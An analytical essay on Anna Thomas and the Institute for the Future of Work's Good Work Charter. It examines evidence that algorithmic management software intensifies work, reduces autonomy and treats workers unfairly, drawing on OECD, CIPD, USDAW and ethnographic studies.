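# Anna Thomas on algorithmic management and job quality

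## Anna Thomas and the idea of good work

Anna Thomas is a British former employment barrister and a co-founder of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a London charity that studies how technology changes working life. She argues that the debate about automation focuses on how many jobs machines will remove and neglects what happens to the jobs that remain. Software now draws up rotas, sets targets and times tasks in many workplaces. Thomas thinks this software can make work more intense, less free and less fair even where nobody loses a job, and that governments should take that as seriously as unemployment.

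According to London Tech Week's speaker profile *Anna Thomas*, she practised at Devereux Chambers and was a counsel to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. She then became head of policy for the Future of Work Commission, an independent inquiry convened in 2016 by Tom Watson, then deputy leader of the Labour Party. In its report, the Future of Work Commission (2017) described good work as part of people's identities, and changes to work as a political matter that governments should not leave to markets. Thomas co-founded the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) with Christopher Pissarides, who won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Economics for work on labour markets, and Naomi Climer, an engineer and former president of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, according to the institute's *The team*. The Mayor of London's *Mayor announces tech pioneer Baroness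 Lane-Fox as Chair* (2026) records that Sadiq Khan made Thomas deputy chair of a new advisory group, the London AI and Jobs Taskforce, in April 2026. The taskforce has since reported, and the Greater London Authority gave IFOW a grant for research to support the taskforce.

Little of the work is Thomas's alone. She has written short articles under her own name, but IFOW issued its statement of principles as an institution, and longer studies such as *The Amazonian Era* (2021) have more than one author.

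### Algorithmic management and job quality

Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate, direct, monitor or evaluate work, whether or not a human manager makes the final decision. The software does not have to use AI. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* divides the practice into fifteen uses. Some tools instruct workers, for example by allocating schedules or giving step-by-step directions. Others monitor workers and may track their speed, location, fatigue or the tone of a phone call. Others set targets, reward or sanction performance, and keep leaderboards.

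The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries, not including Britain. In the United States, 90% of managers reported that their firm had at least one algorithmic management tool. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure in Japan was 40%. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which covers firms that only log working time electronically as well as those whose software ranks and penalises staff.

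Job quality means how good a job is for the person doing it, judged by factors such as pay, security, control, workload and health. Neither definition implies that algorithmic management lowers job quality. A tool that detects fatigue in lorry drivers could prevent crashes but also make drivers feel watched all day.

### The Good Work Charter

Good work is IFOW's term for work that offers dignity, autonomy, equality, fair pay and conditions, support and learning, and not employment alone. The Institute for the Future of Work's *The Good Work Charter* (2018) sets the idea out on a single page as ten principles. In paraphrase, they are:

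1. **Access:** good work should be open to everyone.
2. **Fair pay:** people should receive a fair rate for what they do.
3. **Fair conditions:** both the conditions of work and the terms that govern them should be fair.
4. **Equality:** employers should treat people equally and not discriminate.
5. **Dignity:** work should uphold the dignity of the person doing it.
6. **Autonomy:** work should promote people's independence.
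7. **Wellbeing:** work should be good for body and mind.
8. **Support:** workers should have people and institutions able to represent them.
9. **Participation:** workers should have a part in setting and improving their conditions.
10. **Learning:** training and career guidance should be available throughout life.

The principle called "support" concerns representation, which in practice often means a trade union, though the label can suggest help from a manager. Access and equality, unlike pay, are hard to judge from a single job, because a job can be excellent for the person who holds it and still be closed to disabled applicants.

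IFOW wanted the Charter to make institutions prioritise creating good work, to widen discussion of the social and economic conditions for it, and to lead to practical solutions. It thought government could consult the principles when drawing up industrial strategy, engineers when considering how their designs will be used, employers when introducing technology, and investors when choosing where to put money. IFOW's web page about the Charter also lists unions, regulators and researchers as users. According to that page, the principles came from a panel of experts who used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer questions in rounds and revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Evidence reviews, workshops and a public dialogue followed.

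The Charter is not binding, but the Institute for the Future of Work says each principle brings together existing rights. It sets out the treaties, statutes, official codes and AI guidance behind all ten principles in *The Good Work Charter Toolkit*. *The New Frontier*, a report from a cross-party group of British parliamentarians, endorsed the Charter and linked it to the European Social Charter and the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

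Some principles have much more legal backing than others. Fair pay is well supported. IFOW cites the UN covenant, the National Minimum Wage Act 1998 and the equal pay provisions of the Equality Act 2010, and it notes a Council of Europe committee's warning about fairness and transparency where algorithms set pay. If a pay algorithm takes someone below the minimum wage, that person has a legal claim whatever the software's other merits. Wellbeing also has strong legal backing, from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the common law.

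In job quality research, autonomy usually means workers' control over when and how they work and the criteria by which their work is judged. IFOW defines its principle of autonomy more broadly, as independence in decisions about one's life, together with informed choice and privacy. The sources it cites include the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, data protection law, the Modern Slavery Act 2015 and the regulations on flexible working. Those laws forbid coercion, restrict what an employer may do with personal data and let an employee ask for different hours, but they do not give workers a general right to decide their own hours or methods.

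### Good work as the basis of a moral economy

*The Future of Good Work* (Thomas, 2019) argues that a government should put good work ahead of growth or full employment. The article carries Thomas's byline, but a note at the foot credits it jointly to her and Climer. They trace the Charter to a shorter set of principles by the philosopher Michael Sandel, for whom good work should be accessible to everyone and promote dignity, autonomy and security. The Charter has no separate heading for security, which presumably falls under fair conditions. Thomas and Climer wanted to join moral philosophy, law, economics, trade unionism and business in one framework, because they thought separate initiatives for fairer work would have more influence together. They hoped the result would help lay the foundations of a "modern moral economy", roughly an economy that people judge by whether it meets human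 needs fairly.

The article came out of *The future of good work*, a longer discussion paper from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) that gives the full reasoning. IFOW argues that new jobs and higher productivity are essential, but only as means of meeting people's needs, above all inclusion, human development and an escape from poverty. It links the most pressing of those needs to inequality, so raising average living standards is not enough as a goal, because an average can rise while people at the bottom gain nothing. Policy therefore has to increase wealth and distribute it better at the same time, and IFOW holds that making work better and fairer is the best way to do both.

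The argument depends most on its last step. Someone could accept the earlier steps and still prefer taxes and benefits, which move money to poorer households without redesigning anyone's job. I think the authors would agree that the better defence of the last step is not about money.

A benefit payment can make up for a low wage, but the Future of Work Commission argued that people do not work just to pay the bills. It said that good work also enriches their lives and helps them be better citizens.

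Thomas (2019) was more practical in *Setting the Vision*, which she wrote alone two months later. She complained that people cut the future of work into "bite-sized chunks" such as skills or automation forecasts, and she reported from a conference that employers seemed keen on guidance about new technology as long as it was not prescriptive. She concluded that the Charter, then still out for public consultation, would be most useful as a framework for writing such guidance with businesses.

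### Employment, satisfaction and measured job quality

Thomas separates good work from simply having a job. In a 2023 Guardian article, republished by the Institute for the Future of Work as *Human values, as well as AI, must be at the core* (2023), she objected that ministers often judge the economy by unemployment figures. Unemployment was then close to a record low, yet a parliamentary committee had linked AI at firms such as Amazon and Royal Mail to anxiety and overwork. She wrote that she was concerned about "automated systems eroding conditions for workers" rather than robots taking jobs. She did not think the damage was inevitable. For instance, an AI system that analysed pupil data could give teachers more time to teach.

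Job satisfaction is also distinct from job quality. *Good Work Index 2026* (Zemanik, 2026), published by the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources staff, reports on a YouGov survey of 5,074 working adults. About 70% were satisfied with their job, but only half felt that their pay was appropriate and 30% said their workload was too high. Among those with too much work, 55% were still satisfied, compared with 80% of those whose workload was about right. People can like a job that overloads them, perhaps because they like their colleagues or expected worse. For this reason, Zemanik treats satisfaction as an outcome of job quality.

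The CIPD measures job quality on seven dimensions: pay and benefits, contracts, work–life balance, job design, relationships, voice, and health and wellbeing. As the Economics Observatory's *Good work* points out, these take in both subjective and objective aspects of work. The CIPD builds statistical sub-indices from the answers. Nine questions about line managers, for example, make up one of them, and satisfaction runs from 38% in the quarter of workers who rate their managers lowest to 89% in the quarter who rate them highest. (That is a correlation. Someone miserable at work for other reasons may also mark down the boss.)

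The CIPD's index overlaps a lot with the Charter, though the CIPD has no separate dimension for access or equality and IFOW has none for relationships with colleagues. The larger difference is in purpose, because the index describes the jobs people have, while the Charter sets out what jobs ought to be like, without survey questions, a scale or a pass mark. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work* describes a separate yearly series in which IFOW measures access to good work across 203 local authorities. Those figures are for places, so an employer could not use them to judge a particular piece of software.

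### A hard case: the rota that pays more

Suppose a supermarket chain replaces its fixed rotas with software that forecasts demand and assigns shifts four days ahead. Unpopular shifts pay more, so most people's weekly pay goes up. The software never schedules an early start straight after a late finish, and accidents fall. But staff can no longer choose their hours or swap shifts.

Fair pay has improved and autonomy has got worse. The effect on wellbeing is mixed, with fewer injuries but more strain on anyone who has to arrange childcare at four days' notice. If most of those people are women, equality is affected too. IFOW calls its principles interdependent and expects improvement in one area to be "likely to support" improvement in others. That is reasonable for, say, conditions and health, but it doesn't help here because central control of the rota produces both the gains and the loss.

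If IFOW weighted pay, safety and control over hours, its verdict on the change would depend on the weights somebody chose. For example, if the change scored plus two for pay, plus one for safety and minus four for control over hours, the total would be minus one with equal weights but plus one if pay counted double. Workers would not all choose the same weights. In the CIPD survey, 77% of people on temporary, zero-hours or short-hours contracts said that the contract suited them, while the other 23% did not say so.

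Paying a premium does not entitle the chain to ignore the rest periods in the Working Time Regulations 1998 or to run a rota that unlawfully discriminates. Above those minimums, however, control over hours has less legal protection than the other interests at stake. The Employment Rights Act 2025, which Zemanik describes as partly an attempt to make work more secure, may change that somewhat as it comes into force.

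The best reply from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) is that employers should use the Charter as a checklist for finding harms, as its text recommends, and not to add up a total. Working through its ten principles, a manager who had seen only the pay and accident figures would have to record that staff had lost control of their hours. IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* uses the same principles to help employers assess how a system may affect work, and IFOW designed it to involve workers and their representatives while the system can still change. Support and participation are among the principles, so the Charter does give the supermarket guidance on who should take part in the decision, but not on what they should decide.

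There is some evidence that this can work. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, ran a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms, where workers, managers and works council representatives discussed a simulated algorithmic management system. They agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality. The supermarket might similarly keep the premium and the rest rule but let staff swap shifts within them. If that would work, much of the conflict came from the design and not from scheduling software as such. Three firms and a simulation are a small base, as Milanez acknowledges, and the participants' judgement that a design will work is weaker evidence than a year of running it. German works councils also have legal powers that most British shop workers' representatives lack.

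I find the reply convincing as a defence of the Charter, but it has a price.

A checklist can show that software has damaged autonomy, but anyone who claims that the software has made the job worse overall needs a further argument about how much autonomy matters compared with pay or safety. The reply also leaves the trade-offs to bargaining, where employers and workers seldom have equal power. The Democracy Collaborative's *Employment Charters* says of such charters in general that they are unenforceable, and that without unions, supportive policy or similar mechanisms, workers often depend on the employer's goodwill. A supermarket with a recognised union could use the ten headings as an agenda for negotiating the rota, but where there is no union, the manager who bought the software may well fill in the checklist.

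## How software records, directs and corrects work

The supermarket was imaginary, but Thomas has also studied real systems. She wrote *The Amazonian Era* with Abigail Gilbert, a principal researcher at the Institute for the Future of Work, which published it in May 2021 and revised it that November. They argue that the problem is treating humans as machines, not replacing them with machines. The title refers to the spread of gig-economy methods to ordinary employers. The institute says that firms can now download those methods as a package, and that the pandemic sped up the development of such systems.

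Gilbert and Thomas interviewed workers, ran focus groups, visited an Amazon site and did case studies of three firms. They also reviewed 30 Connected Worker Platforms, software that instructs, schedules and monitors people who do not work at desks. This is good evidence of how such systems operate, but three firms and one site visit cannot show how common the worst practices are.

The platforms show what vendors think employers want. Gilbert (2023) reports in *Reframing Automation* that some vendors promise to cut "non-productive time" and that some openly aim to reduce workers' discretion. These sales claims don't prove that a product works as promised, and Gilbert adds that its effects also depend on how a firm uses it.

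### The human data cycle

Gilbert and Thomas describe these systems with a three-stage model, the human data cycle. They adapted it from Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht's *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation* (2020), which divides control by software into representation, direction and intervention, using Uber drivers as a case study.

In the first stage, software turns work into data, such as the start and finish time of each job. It leaves out any work the record has no field for, such as calming an angry customer. The second stage uses the data to set a standard, which might be a time per task, a number of tasks per shift or an approved method. In the third stage, the employer or the software responds to any difference between the record and the standard. Gilbert lists rewards such as extra hours, more pay or a high place in a ratings table, and penalties such as fewer hours,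 no promotion or dismissal. The worker's response produces new data, which starts the cycle again.

Gilbert and Thomas's report describes an engineer, whom they call Sarah, who was expected to log 95% of her time against tasks. On a seven-hour shift, that would leave 21 minutes for rest and anything else the system did not count as a task. The standard takes effect in the third stage. If an engineer logs 90%, a manager can raise the shortfall with her, or software can use it when allocating work. Gilbert later cited a 95% task rate with 5% rest as an example of work intensification, which means more tasks or effort within the same working time.

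The standard can be a method instead of a time. Gilbert also gives the example of a factory worker who must follow a single method and take photographs to prove it. That worker could have plenty of time and still have almost no say in how to do the job.

### A worked example

These figures are illustrative and do not come from Sarah's employer. Three engineers do the same repair in 50, 60 and 70 minutes, and the fastest time becomes the standard. The software schedules seven repairs in a seven-hour shift, because seven 50-minute repairs fit into 95% of the shift, or 399 minutes. The engineer who needs 60 minutes per repair will work the whole 420 minutes without a break, and the slowest will run 70 minutes over.

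The result depends heavily on whose time becomes the standard:

| Standard | Tasks scheduled | Minutes needed by the 50-minute engineer | By the 60-minute engineer | By the 70-minute engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (50 minutes) | 7 | 350 | 420 | 490 |
| Average (60 minutes) | 6 | 300 | 360 | 420 |
| Slowest (70 minutes) | 5 | 250 | 300 | 350 |

With the fastest standard, even the quickest engineer logs only 350 minutes of a seven-hour shift, or 83%, and misses the 95% target of 399 minutes unless she finds something else to log. If she then gets eight seconds faster at each task, she can fit an eighth task into the 399 minutes, but the engineer who takes 60 minutes per task needs eight hours to do the same work, an hour longer than the shift.

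The second round of the cycle can make this worse. If the 60-minute engineer skips her break to finish seven tasks, the record shows that seven tasks are possible. Unless the software also logs breaks, nobody looking at the data can tell that she skipped hers.

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) found discrepancies between the labour that Amazon's warehouse system tracked and the labour that people had put in, which somebody had to step in to resolve. The warehouses track labour through handheld devices and barcodes on products and badges. The two-year ethnography drew on interviews with 16 workers and on workers' online communities.

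### Fully and semi-automated decisions

A decision is fully automated if software makes it and carries it out, for example by sending an engineer straight to the next job. It is semi-automated if the software scores or recommends and a person decides, as when a manager reads a list of low performers and chooses whom to warn. Gilbert and Thomas hold that human design choices shape both. In the worked example, somebody chose to count only logged tasks, require 95% and use the fastest time. Because of those choices, the 60-minute engineer loses her break whether she gets her schedule from an app or a supervisor.

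The model was built on Uber, but its three stages do not require full automation. *Algorithmic Management*, a 2024 review of the research, uses a scale devised by the sociologist Alex Wood. Systems are "conditional" if human managers step in when the software prompts them, "high" if the software can run without them, and "full" if managers cannot intervene at all. Most known systems are conditional and ride-hailing is a rare example of the high level, so a model built on Uber could exaggerate how much software decides elsewhere. Even so, the review cites research at Amazon which found that management there largely meant carrying out decisions based on data analytics.

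A human decision-maker still matters. If a repair took 90 minutes because a part was missing, a manager who knows this can ignore the red flag. But managers can do this only when they have the time and authority to overrule the score, and a firm that bought the software to save on supervision may not have given them either.

### Six effects and seven types

*The Amazonian Era* distinguishes six effects that technology can have on work: substitution, transference, telepresence, creation, augmentation and intensification. Only substitution matches the usual picture of automation, in which a machine takes over what a person did.

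Gilbert revised the list in 2023 in a paper she wrote alone, though its acknowledgements credit Thomas with the idea of reframing automation. Gilbert's version reappears in a chapter of the Institute for the Future of Work's *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025), the final report of a three-year research programme. Thomas wrote that chapter with Gilbert, Oliver Nash and Kester Brewin. Most of the examples below are Gilbert's.

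| Effect in 2021 | Type in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Displacement | Chatbots replace customer service staff |
| Transference | No separate type | Checkout staff run tills and also help customers at self-service machines |
| Telepresence | Telepresence | A technician in Vietnam controls a robot in an American warehouse |
| Creation | Creation | A business employs prompt engineers |
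| Augmentation | High discretion augmentation | A radiographer uses AI to help judge whether a growth is cancerous |
| Augmentation | Low discretion augmentation | An app gives taxi drivers their route, so they need less local knowledge |
| Intensification | Intensification | A worker has a 95% task rate and 5% rest |
| None | Matching | A platform pairs drivers with passengers |

Gilbert uses "displacement" only for technology that reduces the demand for a whole job, so the term is narrower than "substitution" may sound. Intensification now covers most of what was called transference. When managers overestimate how much labour a machine will save, the leftover work falls on people in neighbouring jobs, such as the checkout staff. The 2025 chapter still lists transferring tasks among the things automation does.

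The split in augmentation is the most useful change. "Augmentation" can mean either a repair guide that Sarah consults when she is stuck or one that makes her follow its steps in order, though the word sounds like good news for the worker in both cases. Sarah still uses her own judgement with the first guide, but the second lets her employer hire somebody with less judgement. Gilbert describes how software can record an experienced worker's methods and give them to novices as live instructions. The employer can pay the novices less, and the experienced worker loses bargaining power.

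Gilbert admits that economists have not settled where augmentation ends and intensification begins. A tool that speeds up each repair does both if the employer fills the time saved with more repairs. She also cites research in which routine improved job quality and even made workers more creative. The types work better as questions to ask about a system than as categories for sorting systems. The Institute for the Future of Work found in its case studies that firms generally combined some task substitution with other types.

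### A new kind of control, or Taylor with better instruments?

Timing workers and turning the results into targets is an old practice. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor made it the basis of what he called scientific management. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he wanted managers to gather workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules. Managers would then plan each man's work at least a day ahead, usually with written instructions that fixed the method and the exact time allowed. A man who finished correctly and on time earned a bonus of 30% to 100%.

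Taylor's method of setting the time was, if anything, harsher than the one in the worked example. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (a later printing, 1919), he describes finding 10 or 15 especially skilful men, timing each elementary movement with a stopwatch, discarding the slow and useless movements, and joining the quickest ones into a single series. The resulting standard could be faster than any one man had ever worked.

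Taylor's best-known case was the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. About 75 men were each loading 12½ tons a day, and Taylor decided that a first-class man should load 47. He offered the first recruit $1.85 a day instead of $1.15, which was 61% more pay for nearly four times the output. His team had picked out only four of the 75 men as physically able to keep up the new rate, though Taylor insisted that no task should injure a man's health.

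All three stages of the human data cycle appear here, including the capture of workers' knowledge, and so does workers' resistance. Taylor complained that in nineteen out of twenty establishments men deliberately worked slowly while pretending to work fast. Cheon and Erickson found Amazon workers using what they called "tricks" against the tracking system. The researchers compare these tricks with the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw factory workers play to beat their quotas, which made dull work bearable and also raised the company's output.

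The argument that algorithmic management differs in kind from Taylor's methods rests on its speed, continuity and reach. Software can time everyone on every task, whereas Taylor's observer timed a few people for a while and left. It can also change the next job during the shift instead of following a plan prepared the day before. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Control and coordination through algorithms*, discussing the framework that Gilbert and Thomas adapted, similarly describes algorithmic regulation as more dynamic than earlier forms of control. A firm can also buy a platform with the method built in instead of employing its own time-study men. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) goes further, arguing that continuous, opaque surveillance moves authority from supervisors to algorithms.

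That last claim is too strong for most workplaces, because many systems still depend on managers. The claim about speed and continuity is much better founded. A standard that can tighten every week based on workers' own records puts a different kind of pressure on them than a time an engineer set once with a stopwatch. Taylor also promised extra pay to men who met the standard, while an employer can run the human data cycle on penalties alone. Still, the idea of control is Taylor's, and "era" suggests a cleaner break than the evidence supports. *Algorithmic Management* makes a related criticism of the wider research, which has focused on platforms and warehouses and paid too little attention to history to establish what is new.

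The same review describes a study of wearable devices by Martin Krzywdzinski and colleagues. In labour-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power, the devices standardised tasks, left workers fewer decisions to make and led to staff cuts. Where workers had strong bargaining power, the same standardisation made the work less intense. The study covered only short-term effects, but it suggests that a time standard does not by itself determine how hard people have to work.

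## The case that algorithmic management harms intensity, autonomy and fairness

Gilbert and Thomas accept that people choose how algorithmic management systems work, but conclude that employers are using them in ways that damage jobs. They claim that the systems make work more intense, reduce workers' autonomy and lead to unfair treatment. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a system can do one of these things without the others. A warehouse, for example, might set easy targets but still dictate workers' every movement.

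### Intensity

In the human data cycle, people who meet a target may help to raise the next one, and work that the software doesn't record doesn't count. If the employer also penalises low scores, people have to fit more recorded work into the same hours, along with any unrecorded work they can't avoid.

The clearest example in *The Amazonian Era* comes from Amazon, where temporary staff were told to pack at 120% and got a warning at 80% or below. Suppose 100% means 100 parcels an hour. Staff would then have to pack 120, or one every 30 seconds, and would get a warning at 80 or below. If the firm later made 120 parcels the new 100%, the warning would come at 96, so someone who packs 95 would get one without having slowed down.

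The Amazon figures show a demanding target, but establishing that it is rising would take a record of the same warehouse's rates over months or years. Temporary staff may also be a special case, since those hoping for a permanent contract might accept demands that others would refuse.

*Understanding Technology and Automation* (2022), by the British shopworkers' union USDAW, gives an older example of how saved effort can turn into extra work. Barcodes spared checkout staff from keying in the price of each item, but in many workplaces managers then expected them to serve customers faster. The union also reports that customers who struggle with new technology take out their frustration on staff. A system that measures only scanning speed would not record the time and effort staff spend dealing with this.

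Barcodes are much simpler than a Connected Worker Platform, though, and it was managers who asked for more speed. The main objection to the intensity claim is that it may blame software for what employers would have done anyway. A packing rate measures output, which can rise without anyone working harder if the boxes are moved closer to the bench. Even where people are working harder, the reason may be that there are fewer of them. In its 2019 industrial strategy for retail, USDAW blamed constant restructures, store closures and contract changes for overworking shop staff. It said the sector had raised productivity by making staff work harder without any real improvement in wages.

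Gilbert and Thomas could answer that software makes it easier to run a shop with too few people, because a manager can see every idle minute and fill it. This is plausible, but it makes software a means of intensifying work and not the whole cause. The harm would then probably be worst where employers are cutting costs and workers can't refuse. That fits the wearable-device study, in which the results depended on workers' bargaining power.

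Independent surveys do little to separate the two causes. The CIPD's workload figures cover overwork of every kind. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) comes closer because it surveyed managers about particular tools. Among managers who used them, 27% said protection of workers' physical and mental health was inadequate. Managers have some reason to play down such problems, so the figure deserves attention, but it does not measure pace or workload.

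The OECD also found that managers reported more concerns in countries where firms used more tools. Over three-quarters of American managers said their firms had at least ten of the fifteen types, and the United States had the largest share of managers reporting problems. The comparison covers only six countries, so the pattern could have many other explanations.

### Autonomy

Software can reduce each part of a worker's autonomy. Scheduling tools can set the hours, step-by-step instructions can set the method, and automatic scoring can set the criteria for judging the work. In the European countries the OECD surveyed, 69% of managers said their firms had tools to instruct workers and 67% had tools to monitor them, but only 35% had tools to evaluate them. In Japan, only 11% had evaluation tools. Outside the United States, then, firms have been slowest to adopt tools that evaluate workers.

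These figures can't show that workers have lost autonomy, because many had little to begin with. A shop assistant whose manager wrote the rota by hand didn't choose her own hours either. The developers of Connected Worker Platforms claim that their products make workers more independent, and sometimes they may be right. A new engineer with a good repair guide on her phone doesn't have to wait for a supervisor to explain the job. But she may not be allowed to depart from the guide, and some vendors sell their software to employers as a way to reduce workers' discretion.

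Managers themselves seem to gain some autonomy. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, for reasons that included better information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. A survey of managers can't show whether that freedom came at the expense of the staff below them.

Evidence from workers who like algorithmic management is harder for Gilbert and Thomas to answer. Lindsey Cameron (2024), a professor at the Wharton School, did a seven-year qualitative study of ride-hailing. Many of the drivers said they liked the work and found choice in it, although most earlier research had predicted that standardised tasks and surveillance would produce a typical bad job.

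Some drivers generally follow the app's nudges, which Cameron calls engagement. Others practise what she calls deviance, manipulating the information the app receives, for example by turning down several rides in a row to try to push up the price. Both groups came to see themselves as skilful and willingly put their efforts into what the company wanted.

Cameron said in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling* that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of those interactions involve a minor decision, such as which way to drive or whether to rate a passenger. She told Knowledge at Wharton on another occasion that the choice was "small but real".

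Cameron calls ride-hailing a "good bad job" rather than a good one, meaning that its attractions hide problems in how the company has set it up. She separates how drivers feel about the work from how it is structured. Academics call a job bad if it is dangerous or insecure, for example, and a driver can enjoy a job that is both. Her argument would be circular if it treated drivers' complaints as proof that the job was bad and their contentment as proof that it hid its faults well, because then nothing drivers said could count in its favour.

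Cameron's findings rule out the idea that people under algorithmic management always feel powerless, but they are less useful for judging warehouses and shops. Drivers can log off when they like, unlike packers on fixed shifts. Drivers who hate the app can also leave, so those still driving are likely to be more contented. When Cameron said that most people in app-based work enjoy it, she added "or at least think it's better than their alternatives", which is a much lower standard.

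### Fairness

Gilbert and Thomas object that workers often don't know how employers use their data, that uniform targets disadvantage disabled people and carers, and that there may be no human to appeal to. These problems make each other worse. For example, a packer with arthritis might manage 75 parcels an hour in a warehouse that issues warnings below 80. The Equality Act 2010 requires her employer to make reasonable adjustments, and a lower target may well be one. But if the software has no field for adjustments, it will flag her like anyone else. To challenge the warning, she has to know where it came from and find a manager with the power to cancel it.

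The union USDAW reports similar problems among its members: targets may not account for disabilities, automatic scheduling allocates shifts without regard to childcare, and people struggle to reach a manager for support. Retailers have cut many of the human resources staff who used to sort out such problems informally. USDAW does not say how many members each problem affects, so its account is more useful for identifying kinds of unfairness than for judging how common they are.

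The best argument on the other side is that human managers can be unfair too. A supervisor may give the good shifts to friends and leave no record of why. Software applies the same rule to everyone, and the OECD suggests that workers may benefit from more consistent and objective decisions. Among the managers it surveyed, those in the United States commonly thought that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

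Consistency would help a worker whose supervisor dislikes her, but not the packer with arthritis, who complains that the software treats her exactly like everyone else.

The evidence on appeals is stronger. The OECD found that among managers who used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27% said people could not follow the software's logic. A worker will find it very hard to contest a score that a manager can't explain. These findings are probably the best independent support for any part of the case, because they come from the people who run the systems.

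Other results from the same survey suggest limits to the problem. Across the six countries, only 14% of managers said their firms had software to sanction poor performance, compared with 23% for software to reward good performance. Nearly 90% said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, though the OECD says nobody yet knows enough about how well these work.

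An employer could fix much of this and keep the software. Cameron recommends an appeals process and says no algorithm should be able to fire someone for missing a quota. USDAW says the problems often come from how employers introduce technology rather than from the technology itself.

### What the USDAW survey can show

Gilbert and Thomas take their figures on British workers from a 2020 survey of USDAW members, which they compare with one from 2017. In the 2020 survey, 67% were not at all confident that they knew how their employer used their data to assess them, and 65% disagreed that employers consulted staff on new technology. Among members managed by technology, 60% reported problems, but this figure does not apply to shop workers in general.

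USDAW's *Technology and Automation at Work Survey* (2020) was an online form. The union offered a prize draw for a £100 voucher and told members it would use the results to support its campaign. People with a grievance have more reason to fill in such a form. For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 members had had a bad experience, and 30% of them responded compared with 10% of the rest, the union would receive 600 forms from unhappy members and 800 from the others. About 43% of respondents would have had a bad experience, compared with 20% of all members.

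The survey also had no comparison group, such as workers in similar shops without the software. This mattered more than usual in 2020, because the pandemic changed shop work in ways unrelated to algorithms.

Even so, some of the answers are useful without a comparison. People know best whether they feel confident about how their employer uses their data, so the 67% is good evidence that many respondents did not. The survey can also show which complaints are common among respondents, but not how common they are among shop workers generally or whether technology caused them.

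There is some outside evidence on consultation. The Commission on Workers and Technology (2019), an inquiry set up by the Fabian Society and the trade union Community, used a YouGov poll of British employees. USDAW asked the poll's question again, in a different form, in late 2021.

| Survey | Who answered | Result on consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Workers and Technology | British employees whose role new technology had affected | 65% said that nobody had consulted them |
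| USDAW, 2020 | Union members | 65% disagreed that employers consulted staff |
| USDAW, late 2021 | Over 3,300 union members | About 90% said that their employer had failed to consult |
| OECD | Managers in six countries, not including Britain | Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers |

The two figures of 65% match partly by luck, because the questions and the groups differ. Still, the match suggests that lack of consultation is common beyond USDAW's membership. The OECD figure doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it comes from other countries, some of which have works councils, and managers may count a briefing as consultation when their staff would not.

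The Commission on Workers and Technology also found that 73% of people whose employers had consulted them saw the change as positive. Even among those who were not consulted, 51% did. Consultation may improve the technology, or considerate employers may both consult more and choose better systems.

Shop staff were even more positive about technology in Retail Week's *Talking Shop* (2023), where 86% of frontline staff said it helped them do their job more effectively. This is weak evidence, because Retail Week ran the survey of 530 people with Logile, which sells workforce software. The result is also compatible with more intense work, since someone who scans faster is more effective but may be more tired.

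### Where the text and the charts disagree

Gilbert and Thomas make the USDAW results sound worse than their charts show. On the quality of work, they stress that a majority expected technology to have no effect or to make things worse. The chart shows 31% for no effect and 16% for worse, which total 47%, short of a majority. It also shows that 44% expected an improvement, nearly three times as many as expected a decline. Gilbert and Thomas also chose to group "no effect" with "worse", when grouping it with "better" would show that 75% expected no harm.

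The dates are also unclear, because the text seems to switch between the 2017 and 2020 results. Trust for London, which funded the Institute for the Future of Work report, repeats three of the headline figures in its summary. After changes to their jobs in the previous five years, 49% of workers felt less fulfilled by their work, 55.7% felt less valued by their employer and 38% less valued by society. These figures do not match the series labelled 2020. They also cover job changes in general, which in retail included restructures and new contracts as well as new software.

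The two surveys can't support a trend because their years are in doubt and, even if the years were certain, different people chose to answer each time. USDAW also reported that over 40% of members in its joint survey with the Future of Work Commission were concerned about technology's effect on their job security, while in late 2021 it found that one in five were extremely concerned about their job security over the next five years. These figures don't show that fear had halved, because the wording changed and many people are concerned without being extremely concerned.

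### Has the damage reached all ten principles?

Gilbert and Thomas describe a "systematic erosion" of all ten principles in the Good Work Charter. This is a much stronger claim than the three above, and the evidence does not establish it.

"Erosion" requires a decline from an earlier level. Over half of the USDAW members who answered its survey in late 2021 did not think they had received adequate training in workplace technology. That is a failing, but the survey doesn't cover whether training was better before, so it can't show that learning has eroded.

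Fair pay is the hardest principle to fit into the claim. Cameron says that Amazon's warehouse wages are high, especially in rural areas, even though the work often pushes people to their physical and emotional limits. Those wages may still be unfair for such hard work, but they are not evidence that algorithmic management has lowered pay. It is also doubtful that support fits the claim, because in the Charter it means representation. A shop that replaces its human resources manager with an app makes life harder for staff, but they can still belong to a union. On access, an app that doesn't account for childcare may shut some parents out of shop work, while ride-hailing may suit a parent who can't commit to fixed shifts.

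Calling the harm "systematic" could mean that it occurs in most workplaces with such software, but three case studies, a site visit and a survey of volunteers are far too little evidence for that. It could also mean that the harm follows predictably from certain ways of using the software, such as setting targets from recorded output, penalising people who miss them and giving no manager the authority to make exceptions. This second reading is much easier to defend for intensity and fairness. It would apply to the packer with arthritis but not to a firm that uses software only to log working time.

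## What worker and firm surveys show about technology and wellbeing

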